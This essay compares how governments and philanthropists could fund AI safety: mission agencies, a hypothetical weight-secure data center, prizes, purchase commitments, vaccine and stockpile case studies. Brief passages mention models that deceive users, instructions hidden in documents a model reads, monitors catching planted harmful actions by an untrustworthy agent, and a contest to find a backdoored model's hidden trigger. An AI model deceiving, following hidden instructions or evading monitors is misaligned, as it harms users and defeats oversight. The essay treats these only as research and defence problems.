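A grant can pay for computing time, but a university laboratory would be a dangerous place to keep a model that could help people build weapons. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a testing center, CAISI+, that would use a small secure facility for only the most sensitive tests and rely on the Energy Department's national laboratories for the rest. The department already runs large supercomputers and protects nuclear secrets, so it could probably house this work sooner than a new agency could.

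Secrecy is a problem for grants too. Intelligence agencies know a good deal about how hostile states break into computers, but they can't put it in a public call for proposals. An AI company may not want to show its security system to a professor who hopes to publish. A contract can require security clearances and confidentiality, and CAISI's agreements with developers already allow classified testing.

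In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House has also worked directly with AI companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". A permanent office with written rules might answer some of that criticism, but CAISSI could be that office. Whichever office does the work, secrecy makes it harder for outside researchers to find mistakes.

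### Buying protection for other people

An existing department has the least reason to act when the benefits go to people outside it. The Defense Department might buy a secure data center for its own AI systems, but protecting a commercial model used mostly by civilians is further from its mission.

Companies have limited reasons to pay for security. IFP gives the example of a foreign state that hides a flaw in an AI model and plans to exploit it in wartime. The flaw would not affect the developer's profits in peacetime. A company that spent heavily on security might also fall behind competitors that didn't.

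*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Joint public and private investment in security ranked sixth in importance among the priorities. Several authors disclose that they work for firms that could profit from the recommendations, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. The ranking is still informed opinion and doesn't measure how much security the money would buy.

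An agency responsible for reducing the risk to everyone could buy protection that its own staff would never use. Congress could also give this duty and a separate budget to an office in an existing department. That office would be a mission agency by the definition used here, as BARDA is within HHS.

### Keeping people ready for an emergency

Officials may learn of a danger from an evaluation and still not know what to do next. AI policy researcher Akash Wasil argues in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, that the government should prepare its response in advance, as it does for pandemics. He recommends drills, clear responsibilities and quick access to the president. In one possible drill, a whistleblower reveals a way to make a widely used model design a new biological weapon, and officials have little time to act before the method spreads.

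Grant recipients can advise during a crisis, but they have other jobs, and their teams may break up when the money runs out. CAISI could keep people on call if it had more staff. Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan, the director of CAISI+ could put urgent warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing. So emergency response is a reason to fund a permanent team, but not necessarily a new agency.

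### A hypothetical example: a data center that protects a model's weights

The agency, events and sums in this example are hypothetical. The agency wants to stop a hostile state from stealing a powerful model's weights and running the model.

To set the requirement, officials first decide how strong an attacker to plan for. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It sets out protections for "Security Level 5", the highest level defined by the research organization RAND.

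The agency asks for a data center that can run a trained model for government users but doesn't have to train new ones. It sets three conditions:

- Testers who have an employee's badge and password must not be able to take a usable copy of the weights within 90 days.
- Operators must detect any unauthorized change to the model within an hour.
- The model must run at least 80 percent as fast as it would in an ordinary data center.

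The agency lets bidders choose how to do this. One method in the draft standard is to limit how much data can physically leave the protected area. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the outgoing connection carries 100 kilobytes a second. Copying them would take 20 million seconds, or about 231 days, even if a thief controlled the whole connection. The same connection could still send text to 1,000 users at about 100 characters a second each.

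The agency could award competing contracts, paying four teams $15 million each to produce designs and keeping the best two. The designs might differ in how they protect model weights inside the AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues note that protections on some current chips depend partly on the computer's main processor. One team might propose a chip that controls its own memory and can reject requests from that processor. Another might allow only a fixed set of operations that engineers have checked for possible leaks, including leaks that arise when operations are combined.

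Using two different approaches protects against failure better than paying two companies to build nearly the same thing. If both companies relied on the same chip feature, one flaw in it could defeat both designs.

The agency pays up to $150 million for each prototype contract as the work reaches four milestones: $30 million for a detailed design, $50 million when the building passes inspection, $40 million when the chips and software work together, and $30 million when the prototype passes a security test.

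Team A reaches the first two milestones, but its chipmaker then falls more than a year behind. This is a realistic risk because new hardware protections take years to develop. The agency ends Team A's contract after paying $80 million, while Team B continues.

Staff from CAISI and the National Security Agency independently test Team B's prototype by attacking it. They try to trick employees, enter the building and exploit software flaws that the public doesn't know about. They report to officials outside the agency's contracting office, so nobody who chose Team B controls the result.

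In the first test, the testers find a copy of the weights on a backup disk outside the protected area. Team B changes its procedures and passes a second test six months later. The first result is more informative than the second, because testers with 90 days and $15 million can find a bad system but can't be sure that a good one would survive an attacker with several years and $1 billion.

The agency orders a full facility for $900 million. The Federation of American Scientists says an Energy Department supercomputing facility usually costs $400 million to $600 million to build, so this price allows at least 50 percent more for security. Physical security traditionally accounted for 1 to 1.5 percent of a data center's construction cost, according to SIA (2025), a security industry trade association. That would be at most $13.5 million here, which looks far too low for a building with radio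 shielding and shielded equipment racks.

Running the facility costs another $250 million a year. This pays for staff, guards, electricity, replacement chips and a new attack exercise every quarter.

| Stage | Calculation | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Requirement and test plan | — | $10 million |
| Competing designs | 4 × $15 million | $60 million |
| Prototypes | $150 million + $80 million | $230 million |
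| Independent tests | 2 × $15 million | $30 million |
| Full facility | — | $900 million |
| Upkeep for ten years | 10 × $250 million | $2,500 million |
| Total | | $3,730 million |

The agency spends $330 million before it decides whether to buy the facility, and upkeep makes up about two-thirds of the final total. A grant program could have paid for some of the early designs, but it would have been badly suited to the later stages and would not be expected to employ guards for ten years.

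Some experts think the government could start building such a center now. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends detailed design and prototypes using proven technology. The centers would have limited outside connections, software that operators couldn't easily change, and strict controls on who could enter, so RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response, not general commercial service.

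IFP's proposal also starts with a feasibility study and a small prototype, but it ends with full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. The hypothetical center is cheaper partly because it couldn't train a leading model. This limit leaves a large gap in protection, because if the developer kept another copy of the weights where it trained the model, a thief could steal that copy instead.

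A new agency isn't strictly necessary. IFP proposes that the Defense or Energy Department lead construction, with help from other agencies and AI companies. Either department could sign contracts like those in the example, but it would need steady funding and an official who stayed responsible for the whole project.

### How well managed programs perform

The best evidence, from an Air Force program for small businesses, suggests that government buyers can specify too much. From 2018, the program ran conventional and open competitions at the same time. In the conventional ones, companies answered narrow requests, such as one for a material to replace silver paint on aircraft. In the open ones, they could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

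*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared companies that narrowly won awards from the program with companies that narrowly lost, since the two groups should have been similar beforehand. Its main sample was 2,283 companies that had not previously won an award from the program. Winning an open competition raised a company's chance of a later military contract outside the program by 11.4 percentage points, and also increased its patents and venture capital investment. Winning a conventional competition had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but made a company more likely to win another award from the program.

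This is strong causal evidence, at least for small companies doing unclassified work. The later contracts are especially important because the military can use the technology only through one of them. Winning a narrow competition did not make a company more likely to get a later contract, even though the Air Force had chosen the topics.

The study doesn't compare a mission agency with university grants. A buyer with an enormous budget ran both kinds of competition, and Howell and colleagues think the chance of selling to it later encouraged winners of the open competitions to invest. The result supports letting companies suggest solutions to an AI safety agency, and perhaps problems the agency had missed. The data center requirement leaves the design open, so companies can suggest their own solutions.

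The evidence on ARPA-E is weaker. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, startups that won awards later patented at twice the rate of other clean-energy startups, after researchers accounted for other influences on patenting. They still had trouble raising money for full-scale demonstrations, so closer management had not solved the problem of finding a buyer. The National Academies found signs that ARPA-E's approach was working, but had data from only the agency's first six years and no proper control group.

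The National Academies found that about 70 percent of ARPA-E projects changed program director at least once, with no evidence that this harmed the projects. An AI safety agency could therefore probably hire experts for a few years at a time, which may be easier than persuading them to leave industry permanently.

### When a grant is the better choice

Grants suit questions that nobody yet knows how to answer. A university researcher can study why a model deceives its users before people agree on what a solution would look like. An agency that demanded a finished product too early might get software that passed the agency's test but had little other use.

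Grants also spread the money among more people with different ideas. The $330 million spent before the purchase decision in the data center example would pay for more than 500 grants of the average size from Britain's Alignment Project. Most might produce nothing useful, but one wrong guess by a program manager, such as ARIA's guess about the pace of commercial AI, would do less damage.

Researchers with grants can also be more independent than contractors. A grantee who found a way to steal weights from the new data center could usually tell other experts without risking a milestone payment, while a contractor waiting for $30 million might be less eager to report the same flaw. Grantees may still worry about their next application, but the funder usually has less control over what they publish.

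Even the data center would need some research of this kind. Attackers can hide harmful instructions in documents that a model reads, and Thiergart and colleagues say that detecting them reliably is still an unsolved research problem. The agency could give 20 groups $500,000 each, or $10 million in total, to try different ideas. If one group found a method that worked, the agency could add it to the center's requirements and pay engineers to build it.

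## Can prizes and purchase commitments pay for AI safety results?

Prizes and purchase commitments can pay for AI safety results that a funder can describe in advance and check afterward, such as a proof that a program obeys a rule. They don't suit alignment as a whole, because nobody can yet say what a solution would look like. In the data center example, the agency gave Team A $80 million and the team failed. With a prize or purchase commitment, the agency would have lost nothing on Team A, but the team would have had to risk its own money and so would have wanted a much larger reward for success.

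### How large the reward has to be

A company with no other reason to do the work will invest if its chance of success times the reward exceeds its cost. Suppose a project costs $20 million and has a one-in-five chance of success. The reward R must satisfy

0.2 × R > $20 million,

so it has to be more than $100 million.

The reward must be larger when several companies compete for it. Suppose five companies try, each with an independent 20 percent chance of success, and any that succeed are equally likely to finish first. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Each company's chance of winning is a fifth of that, about 13.4 percent, so the reward has to exceed $149 million.

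Late payment raises the required reward again. If the money arrives five years after the company spends its own, and its investors want 10 percent a year, the reward has to be 1.1⁵, or about 1.61, times as large, which brings it to $240 million. If the company also thinks the funder has only an 80 percent chance of keeping its promise, the reward has to be about $300 million.

This doesn't necessarily make pull funding more expensive than grants. The funder pays the $240 million only if someone succeeds, so it pays $161 million on average, five years from now. Discounted at 10 percent a year, that is worth $100 million today, the same as giving all five companies $20 million each. But if the funder raises the reward to $300 million to overcome distrust, and then pays as promised, it spends an extra $25 million on average in today's money without getting anything more in return.

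A government can usually borrow for less than 10 percent, so on these numbers it would do better to give grants. But pull funding has an advantage when companies know more than officials about which ideas will work. A company with a poor idea will take a grant, but it won't spend its own $20 million trying to win a prize. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe pull funding as a supplement to direct research support that reduces the need to pick winners in advance.

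Philanthropists may see the delay as an advantage. Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that a funder whose investments are growing quickly should prefer to pay later, and that waiting could more than double the value of the money. A commenter on the essay pointed out that this works only if the funder expects higher returns than the researcher. If both can double their money in a year, a researcher will value a £2 million prize next year no more than £1 million now.

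Companies may doubt that a funder will keep its promise to pay, and this is partly a legal problem. Once a company has built its laboratory or factory, the buyer can push the price down, as could happen with a smallpox drug. Economists call this hold-up, and Kremer and colleagues want the funder to prevent it by committing to its terms before anyone invests. Delaney adds that a reputable organization that is very unlikely to go bankrupt should hold the money. Even a law may not protect the funds, since Congress reserved $5.6 billion for Project BioShield's purchases and later moved much of it to other uses.

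### Paying for a solution or for its use

A prize winner keeps the money even if nobody uses the solution, but under an advance market commitment, a company earns the full amount only by supplying a useful product on a large scale.

Buyers who have to pay part of the price will refuse a product that meets every technical requirement but doesn't meet their needs. This gives the funder a test that it can't easily write into a specification. Kremer and colleagues consider this most valuable for products that are far from completion, because their final form is hard to predict.

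If the subsidy only adds a fixed amount to the price of each unit, a company with no competitors can build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, but more slowly. A better contract ties the company's share of the fund to the amount it promises to produce each year.

Funders have also used purchase commitments outside vaccine programs. Stan's *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* gives the example of Frontier, a $925 million commitment to buy carbon removal that began in 2022. Buyers had spent a total of only about $30 million on carbon removal before then.

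### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-documented case is a $1.5 billion commitment for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In the mid-2000s, the disease killed more than 700,000 children under five each year in developing countries. A vaccine for the strains common in rich countries already existed, and others for the strains common in poor countries were in late-stage trials. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged the money in 2007. The program opened in 2009 under Gavi, an international organization that helps poorer countries buy vaccines.

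A manufacturer had to promise a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi and the recipient countries shared that cost. In return, the manufacturer received a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of the target of 200 million doses a year. According to Gavi, this money came as an extra $3.50 a dose on about 20 percent of the manufacturer's supply.

In its first contract, for example, the British company GSK promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the target, which entitled it to $225 million. That was enough to add $3.50 to the price of about 64 million of the 300 million doses in the contract. GSK would receive $7 for each of those and $3.50 for each of the rest, an average of $4.25. The higher price came early, when the company was still paying for new factories.

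The table adds up the contracts listed in Gavi's *1st supply agreements*.

| Company | Contracts signed | Total doses | Subsidy | Price per dose without subsidy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| GSK | 2010, 2011, 2013 | 720 million | $540 million | $3.50, later $3.05 |
| Pfizer | 2010, 2011, 2013, 2018 | 930 million | $697.5 million | $3.50, later $2.90 in four-dose vials |
| Serum Institute of India | 2020 | 100 million | $75 million | $2.00 |

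The subsidy was the smaller part of the cost. Gavi spent another $3.3 billion on pneumococcal vaccines between 2009 and 2020.

By the end of 2019 the program had helped 60 countries vaccinate more than 215 million children. Coverage in the countries Gavi supports had reached 49 percent, just above the world average of 48 percent. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the program saved about 700,000 lives, at a cost of $83 per year of healthy life gained. Coverage has kept rising, and in 2025 about 71 percent of the world's infants received all three doses, according to Secure PCV Collaborators' *Historic Milestone*. That figure includes rich countries, so it is little evidence of the commitment's effect.

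It is harder to know how much of this would have happened anyway. Kremer and colleagues compare the program with the introduction of rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance market commitment. Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner, and at the rotavirus pace 67 million fewer infants would have received it. The three economists helped design the commitment, but they acknowledge that they lack a valid comparison for the program as a whole. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* attributes part of the result to other programs and to a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization.

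### The criticism that the vaccines were nearly finished

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières objects that the commitment chose the wrong disease for encouraging research. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that a vaccine had been on the market since 2000 and that poor countries lacked it because of its price. Other manufacturers had also begun developing vaccines before the commitment existed. Pfizer and GSK received 82 percent of the fund.

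The final evaluation published by Gavi supports the charity on this point. Its evaluators interviewed 71 experts and found no evidence that the commitment had sped up research on new products. The evidence supports Stan's claim that the commitment accelerated distribution by around five years, but not the claim that it did the same for development. Manufacturers did develop multi-dose vials, which lowered costs and helped them supply more.

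Supply still fell short at first. MSF counts a shortage of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. The companies had built enough capacity to fill their contracts, but the contracts were based on forecasts that proved too low. Kremer and colleagues note that shortages of rotavirus vaccine were worse.

MSF also thinks the price was too high, because the people who set it knew too little about manufacturing costs. Kremer and colleagues reply that the price had to be high enough for companies to take part, which may be well above the cost of making a dose. They calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was even a 4 percent risk that the companies would refuse the lower price. They admit that this figure depends on how the donors would have used the savings, and that at least one company would probably have accepted less.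 Their argument is a good defense of the original offer, but it is weaker as a defense of paying almost as much a decade later.

The commitment is therefore good evidence that a promise to buy can get companies to build factories for a nearly finished product, but little evidence that one can get an AI safety technology invented. Kremer and colleagues think more distant targets might produce larger benefits, but they also see why politicians avoid them. Companies with a nearly finished product have more reason to lobby, and an official who sponsors a distant target may have left office before anyone reaches it.

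A distant target would also need different rules. Gavi held back some of its money for later entrants, hoping that competition would lower prices. If nobody has yet invented the product, holding money back reduces the reward for inventing it first.

### What contests in AI have bought

DARPA's Grand Challenges were races for driverless vehicles. In 2004 the agency offered $1 million for completing a 142-mile desert course, and no vehicle finished. It doubled the prize for 2005, when five vehicles finished a 132-mile course and a Stanford team won in under seven hours. The people the races drew into the field were probably more valuable than the winning car. Stanford's team leader, Sebastian Thrun, and Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon later worked on Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo.

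The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, is closer to AI safety. DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, asked teams to build AI systems that could find and fix security flaws in widely used software without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). Each finalist received $2 million after the semifinal (DARPA, 2024). The top three then won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, and the organizers added $1.4 million for putting the systems to use, for a total of almost $24 million.

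The organizers planted 63 flaws for the final. The systems found 54 of them and fixed 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams found only 37 percent of the planted flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software.

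This contest was partly push funding, because the semifinal money helped pay for later work and let small companies and university groups keep competing. The extra $1.4 million was closer to an advance market commitment, since only teams that put their technology into real critical infrastructure projects could receive it, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*.

Contests aimed directly at AI safety have been much smaller. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge. This is the problem of getting a model's answers to reflect the information it has learned, even when people can't check those answers. The center paid out $274,000 and received 197 proposals, which included many partial ideas, but nobody solved the problem.

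The Inverse Scaling Prize, also from 2022, offered a pool of $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organizers awarded 11 third prizes but no higher prizes, because no entry met the standard for them. The contest bought 11 useful test sets for a small part of the pool. Researchers at Google soon found that performance on six of the tasks improved again with a still larger model.

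The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition also paid for tests, dividing $250,000 among eight new benchmarks chosen from nearly 100 submissions, according to the center's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. Three of them won $50,000 each, including Cybench, which measures how well language models can carry out cyberattacks. A benchmark is a reasonable thing to reward with a prize because judges can run it themselves, but it only measures a danger and doesn't reduce it.

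Some funders reward finished research. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) describes two rounds of awards, of $27,000 and $48,000, for work on building AI systems that let people correct them. Harms chose the winners alone and calls the process more ad hoc than he would like. Such awards can motivate work only if researchers expect them, so he hopes to make them regular and predictable.

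A larger contest began in October 2026. The nonprofit SFC is offering prizes of $5 million to $20 million for safety inspections at AI companies, according to the Chinese news report *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026). An independent auditor would lead each inspection and hire experts from a rival company to help. The investor Jaan Tallinn is providing at least $5 million. The prizes would pay for inspections, which are easy to count, but a careless inspection may look much like a thorough one.

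### Which safety problems a judge can check

Delaney thinks prizes work best when the funder knows the goal but not who will reach it, and when checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The table builds on his ratings of different kinds of AI safety work.

| Problem | What a judge could check | Fit with pull funding |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about software | Whether a small, trusted program accepts the proof | Good |
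| Verifying how data centers use their chips | Whether a device works at a stated cost and resists tampering | Good |
| Secure hardware | Whether it survives a specified attack | Good, with repeated tests |
| Controlling an untrustworthy AI | How many planted harmful actions a monitor catches | Fair |
| Understanding how models work internally | Whether entrants find a behavior the organizers hid | Good for narrow tasks |
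| Alignment as a whole | Whether experts are convinced | Poor |

Delaney considers verifying computing use the most promising category. If governments agreed to limit the training of powerful AI, they would need a way to check what each other's data centers were doing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed modifying data centers so that they can run trained models but can't train new ones. A funder could offer a prize for a working device or promise to buy a fixed number.

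A purchase commitment for these devices would lack the demand that the vaccine program had. Countries wanted the vaccine, but the owner of a data center gains nothing from a device that limits what the data center can do. Unless a law or treaty required companies to install the devices, the funder could end up buying ones that nobody uses.

Hardware like that in the data center example can pass one test and still be insecure. A funder could hold back half the money for two years and pay it only if no one had broken the design by then. The reward would have to be larger because of the delay, for the reasons given earlier.

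Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, has already had a small prize contest. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to people who could work out the hidden trigger in a model that the firm had tampered with. The problem suited a prize because the organizers knew the answer, which made judging simple. But Delaney warns that the field changes direction quickly, so a prize for one method could be out of date within a year.

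Nobody knows whether prizes or purchase commitments would work for alignment as a whole. Delaney discusses a prize of perhaps billions of dollars that would pay out only if a diverse panel of researchers agreed that alignment was solved. He doubts it is the best approach, because progress will probably come in many small steps. Rethink Priorities studied a similar idea in 2022 and concluded that the main obstacle was finding a question worth that much money. It estimated that a moderately successful $1 billion prize would buy about 175,000 hours of research, at roughly $5,700 an hour. The estimate is very rough, because one junior researcher did the whole study in about 16 hours.

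A commenter on Delaney's essay suggested awarding prizes in hindsight instead of writing specifications. A new jury would look back at a given year's work annually for ten years, and each jury would give $10 million to whoever had done most in that year to make things go well. Covering ten years of work this way would take $1 billion. Later juries would know more about what had mattered. But researchers would have to guess what people who might not judge them for a decade would value, and few could get a loan against the chance of winning.

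### Gaming the target

Even if a funder can check whether a result meets its specification, the specification may be wrong. For example, a funder might offer a prize for a program proven never to crash when asked to open a file. A program that refuses to open any file would qualify, so the specification would also have to require the program to read valid files correctly.

Monitoring an AI agent raises a similar problem. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and the prize goes to the monitor that catches the most. A monitor that flags every action catches all 20 but is useless. A monitor that catches 18 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless actions raises about 118 alarms, of which about 100 are false. The rules therefore need to limit false alarms and computing power, and the organizers need to keep the test actions secret so that nobody can build a monitor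 that recognizes only those.

The AI Cyber Challenge had several defenses of this kind. Its organizers wrote most of the flaws themselves, so language models could not have seen the answers in training. They reduced the scores of teams that submitted many wrong answers, although a team that was wrong half the time lost only 6 percent of its score. A fix also had to keep the software working, so teams could not simply delete the faulty feature.

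In the semifinal, a team got credit for fixing a flaw only if it had itself proved that the flaw existed. This disadvantaged teams that were good at fixing flaws but bad at finding them, and the organizers dropped the rule for the final. They also held three unscored rounds before the final to find problems while they could still correct them. A contest with a single round and a large prize would have given them no chance to make these corrections.

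Letting expert judges decide makes the rules harder to exploit, but entrants may then work on impressing the judges, and disputes can follow. Rethink Priorities argues that people need to know what would win before they enter, and that the approval of a few alignment researchers is not a clear enough standard.

Competition also gives teams a reason to keep secret the findings they might otherwise share, and several may waste time solving the same intermediate problem. Delaney suggests smaller prizes along the way for partial results or informative failures, on condition that the winners publish them.

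### Whether the money attracts the entrants

Some contests attract far more investment than the prize is worth. Twenty-six teams together spent more than $100 million competing for the Ansari XPRIZE, which offered $10 million for a private spacecraft that could carry people. Some teams presumably wanted publicity or hoped to sell space flights later, and others may just have wanted to build a spacecraft.

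For this reason, some people think organizers focus too much on the size of the prize. Rethink Priorities found only a weak link between a contest's cash prize and its visibility, and suggested recruiting respected mathematicians as sponsors. Delaney recommends interesting problems and famous endorsers. One reader of his essay argued that finding possible entrants, persuading them to take part and giving them quick feedback matter more than a large prize.

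This is probably right for essays, benchmarks and small software projects, where entrants mostly contribute their time, but it is less convincing for secure hardware. A team that needs $20 million for custom chips has to persuade investors, who will do roughly the calculation at the start of this section unless they expect other customers. Publicity may even be harmful in security work. Delaney advises against public prizes in sensitive areas, and a public contest to break into a data center that holds a dangerous model would be a clear example of such a prize.

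### Whether prizes would save grantmakers' time

In 2026 several writers on AI safety funding argued that grantmaking can't grow as fast as the money available. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and some of that could go to AI safety. By one count, only 30 to 60 people do serious AI safety grantmaking. At Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders, three people assessed more than $140 million in technical grants in 2025. A prize lets a funder commit a large sum without first assessing every team that might win it.

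The argument is strongest for problems whose solutions can be checked automatically. If a program can verify a proof in minutes, the funder needs almost no extra staff to consider a thousand entries instead of ten. SafeBench needed a panel of judges for fewer than 100 entries.

Writing the rules also takes expert time. The AI Cyber Challenge involved more than 100 organizations over two years, for less than $24 million in prizes. Its organizers had to write new software flaws, build a scoring system and test both. A prize like this could take more work per dollar than a grant. Much of this work would not grow with the size of the prize, so pull funding saves the most labor when the sum is large and the target will stay useful for years.

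## How do mission agencies fail?

Mission agencies can come to depend on one supplier, spend money on things outside their mission, build plants that nobody uses, or lose projects when political leaders change course. All four have happened to BARDA or the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). Offering a prize avoids some of these problems, but a prize would not have kept an anthrax vaccine factory open for 20 years.

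### One company and nearly half the stockpile's budget

Emergent BioSolutions began in 1998 as BioPort, which paid the state of Michigan $25 million for an aging factory and the license for BioThrax, the only anthrax vaccine approved in the United States. The cancellation of VaxGen's contract in 2006 left Emergent as the only seller.

From 2010 through 2018, Emergent's vaccine took more than 40 percent of the Strategic National Stockpile's budget, which averaged $560 million a year, according to The New York Times' *How Emergent BioSolutions Put an ‘Extraordinary Burden’ on the U.S.’s Troubled Stockpile* (2021). The price rose from about $3.35 a dose in 1998 to about $28 in 2010. Over 15 years, making the vaccine cost about a quarter of what Emergent earned from selling it. Emergent's spokeswoman, Nina DeLorenzo, replied that the vaccine and the factory had needed large, long-overdue investments.

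The US government's target was 75 million doses of anthrax vaccine. Soon after the 2001 anthrax attacks, a group of officials guessed that terrorists would not strike more than three cities at once. They assumed the three cities would have 25 million people between them, each needing three doses. They meant the figure as a rough starting point, but it was still the target in 2010.

By then there was evidence that the vaccine added little for most people. In 2007 a consulting firm working for the government calculated that giving out antibiotics immediately after a large outdoor attack would reduce serious illness by more than 80 percent, and that adding the vaccine would reduce it by only another 4 percent. DeLorenzo said this study did not reflect all the research.

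In 2015 the stockpile's managers recommended buying less BioThrax, Emergent's anthrax vaccine. Senators who oversaw the budget opposed the cut, and the government bought $300 million worth. In June 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which then ran the stockpile, announced that it would buy about six million doses a year instead of nine million. Emergent's executives warned health officials that the company might have to shrink and stop supplying some products. Officials then added $100 million to the order, taking the money from BARDA's budget for developing new products.

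A year later, Emergent spent about $200 million in cash on a smallpox vaccine and an anthrax treatment that it could also sell to the stockpile. Rick Bright, one of the officials involved, said he and others felt used. DeLorenzo denied that the purchases showed the company had been better off than it claimed.

The government never funded a 2015 plan to buy tens of millions of N95 masks, and the stockpile held only 12 million when COVID-19 arrived. Robert Kadlec, who oversaw the stockpile at the time, told the Times he could have bought more masks if anthrax supplies had cost less. But he had also been unwilling to cut those supplies, and the White House budget office had refused his request for extra money.

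### The ruined COVID-19 vaccines

In May 2020 HHS gave Emergent a $628 million contract to keep its factories ready to make COVID-19 vaccines. The company's main plant, in Baltimore, had never won regulatory approval to mass-produce anything, and one official called the government's purchases in this period "panic buying", according to a Times story in the NZ Herald.

BARDA knew about the plant's problems. On April 1, its auditors reported "substantial evidence" that the plant did not follow good manufacturing practice. Later that month, FDA inspectors found that employees lacked training for their jobs. BARDA audited the plant again that summer and found three critical problems, yet HHS added $30 million to the contract on July 23. These details come from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022).

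In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson discovered that Emergent had contaminated a batch of its vaccine with AstraZeneca's, which Emergent made in the same plant. The government stopped production in April and let production of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine resume that summer. House investigators counted about 240 million doses lost to poor quality before the shutdown, 60 million that expired in quarantine, and 90 million lost after production resumed. In August 2022 the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) added 135 million, for a total of 525 million. The FDA released about 180 million doses made before the shutdown.

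HHS ended the contract in November 2021, after paying $330 million. It did so "for convenience", which meant it did not have to prove that Emergent was at fault. BARDA's director told the investigators that HHS wanted to avoid a long and expensive legal fight.

Emergent BioSolutions may also have hidden a problem from the FDA. About an hour before inspectors toured the plant in February 2021, employees took yellow warning tags off two containers of vaccine material, then put them back that evening. A consultant hired by Emergent believed they did this to avoid drawing attention to the containers. Emergent denied knowingly misleading the FDA or its partners, and said nobody had tried to make two new viral vaccines in the same plant before.

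The investigators worked for Democratic committee leaders and were examining a contract from the first Trump administration, so they had a political reason to be harsh. But their strongest evidence comes from BARDA's audits and Emergent's own emails. The auditors found the problems in time, but officials went ahead with the contract.

### How to prove capture

People who call an agency captured usually mean that it serves the firms it pays or oversees instead of the public. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think people make this accusation too easily. They would require a defensible account of what the public interest was, evidence that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted, and evidence that the industry deliberately and effectively pushed for the change. They were writing about regulators, but their test also works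 for an agency that buys things.

The first two parts are fairly strong in Emergent's case. The stockpile's managers had recommended buying less, but the government bought more than they advised. Emergent also clearly tried to influence the decision. It spent an average of $3 million a year on lobbying after 2010 and more than $4 million in 2015.

It is harder to show that the lobbying caused the purchases, because Congress might have protected them anyway. Many members had been afraid of anthrax since the 2001 letters, some of which went to Congress. Nicole Lurie, the senior health official who had tried to reduce the purchases, said Republicans were accusing the Obama administration of being soft on terrorism.

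A sole buyer facing a sole seller may also have to pay more than it would like, even if its officials are honest. For example, if replacing Emergent's factory would have cost the government $500 million, paying an extra $100 million to keep the company in business would have been worthwhile as long as the risk of losing it was more than 20 percent. Richard Hatchett, another official on the calls with Emergent, essentially argued that when only one company can supply a product, its customer needs that company to survive.

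The most useful evidence would be Emergent's accounts from early 2016, checked by an independent auditor. If the company was close to closing the factory, the government probably paid the $100 million because it depended on Emergent. If the company had plenty of cash and officials never asked about its finances, capture would be a better explanation, though carelessness is also possible. The acquisitions a year later make it less likely that the factory was close to closing, but they don't rule it out.

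HHS committed nearly $5 billion to stockpile purchases unrelated to COVID-19 from fiscal year 2015 through 2021, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022). The Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* attributes three-quarters of this spending to anthrax and smallpox. Some of that money went to other companies, which suggests that officials' own fear of bioterrorism explains part of the pattern.

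In March 2024, Emergent BioSolutions (2024) complained that the government had not made clear when it would buy the company's newer anthrax vaccine, or how much. A thoroughly captured agency would probably have treated its supplier better. It is reasonable to suspect that Emergent had captured the agency in 2015 and 2016, but the public evidence does not prove it.

### Second suppliers and expert reviews

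The government spent years trying to develop a second anthrax vaccine. By 2019 there were three leading candidates, one of them Emergent's. That July HHS committed to buying millions of doses of Emergent's candidate before the FDA had approved it, and stopped funding the others.

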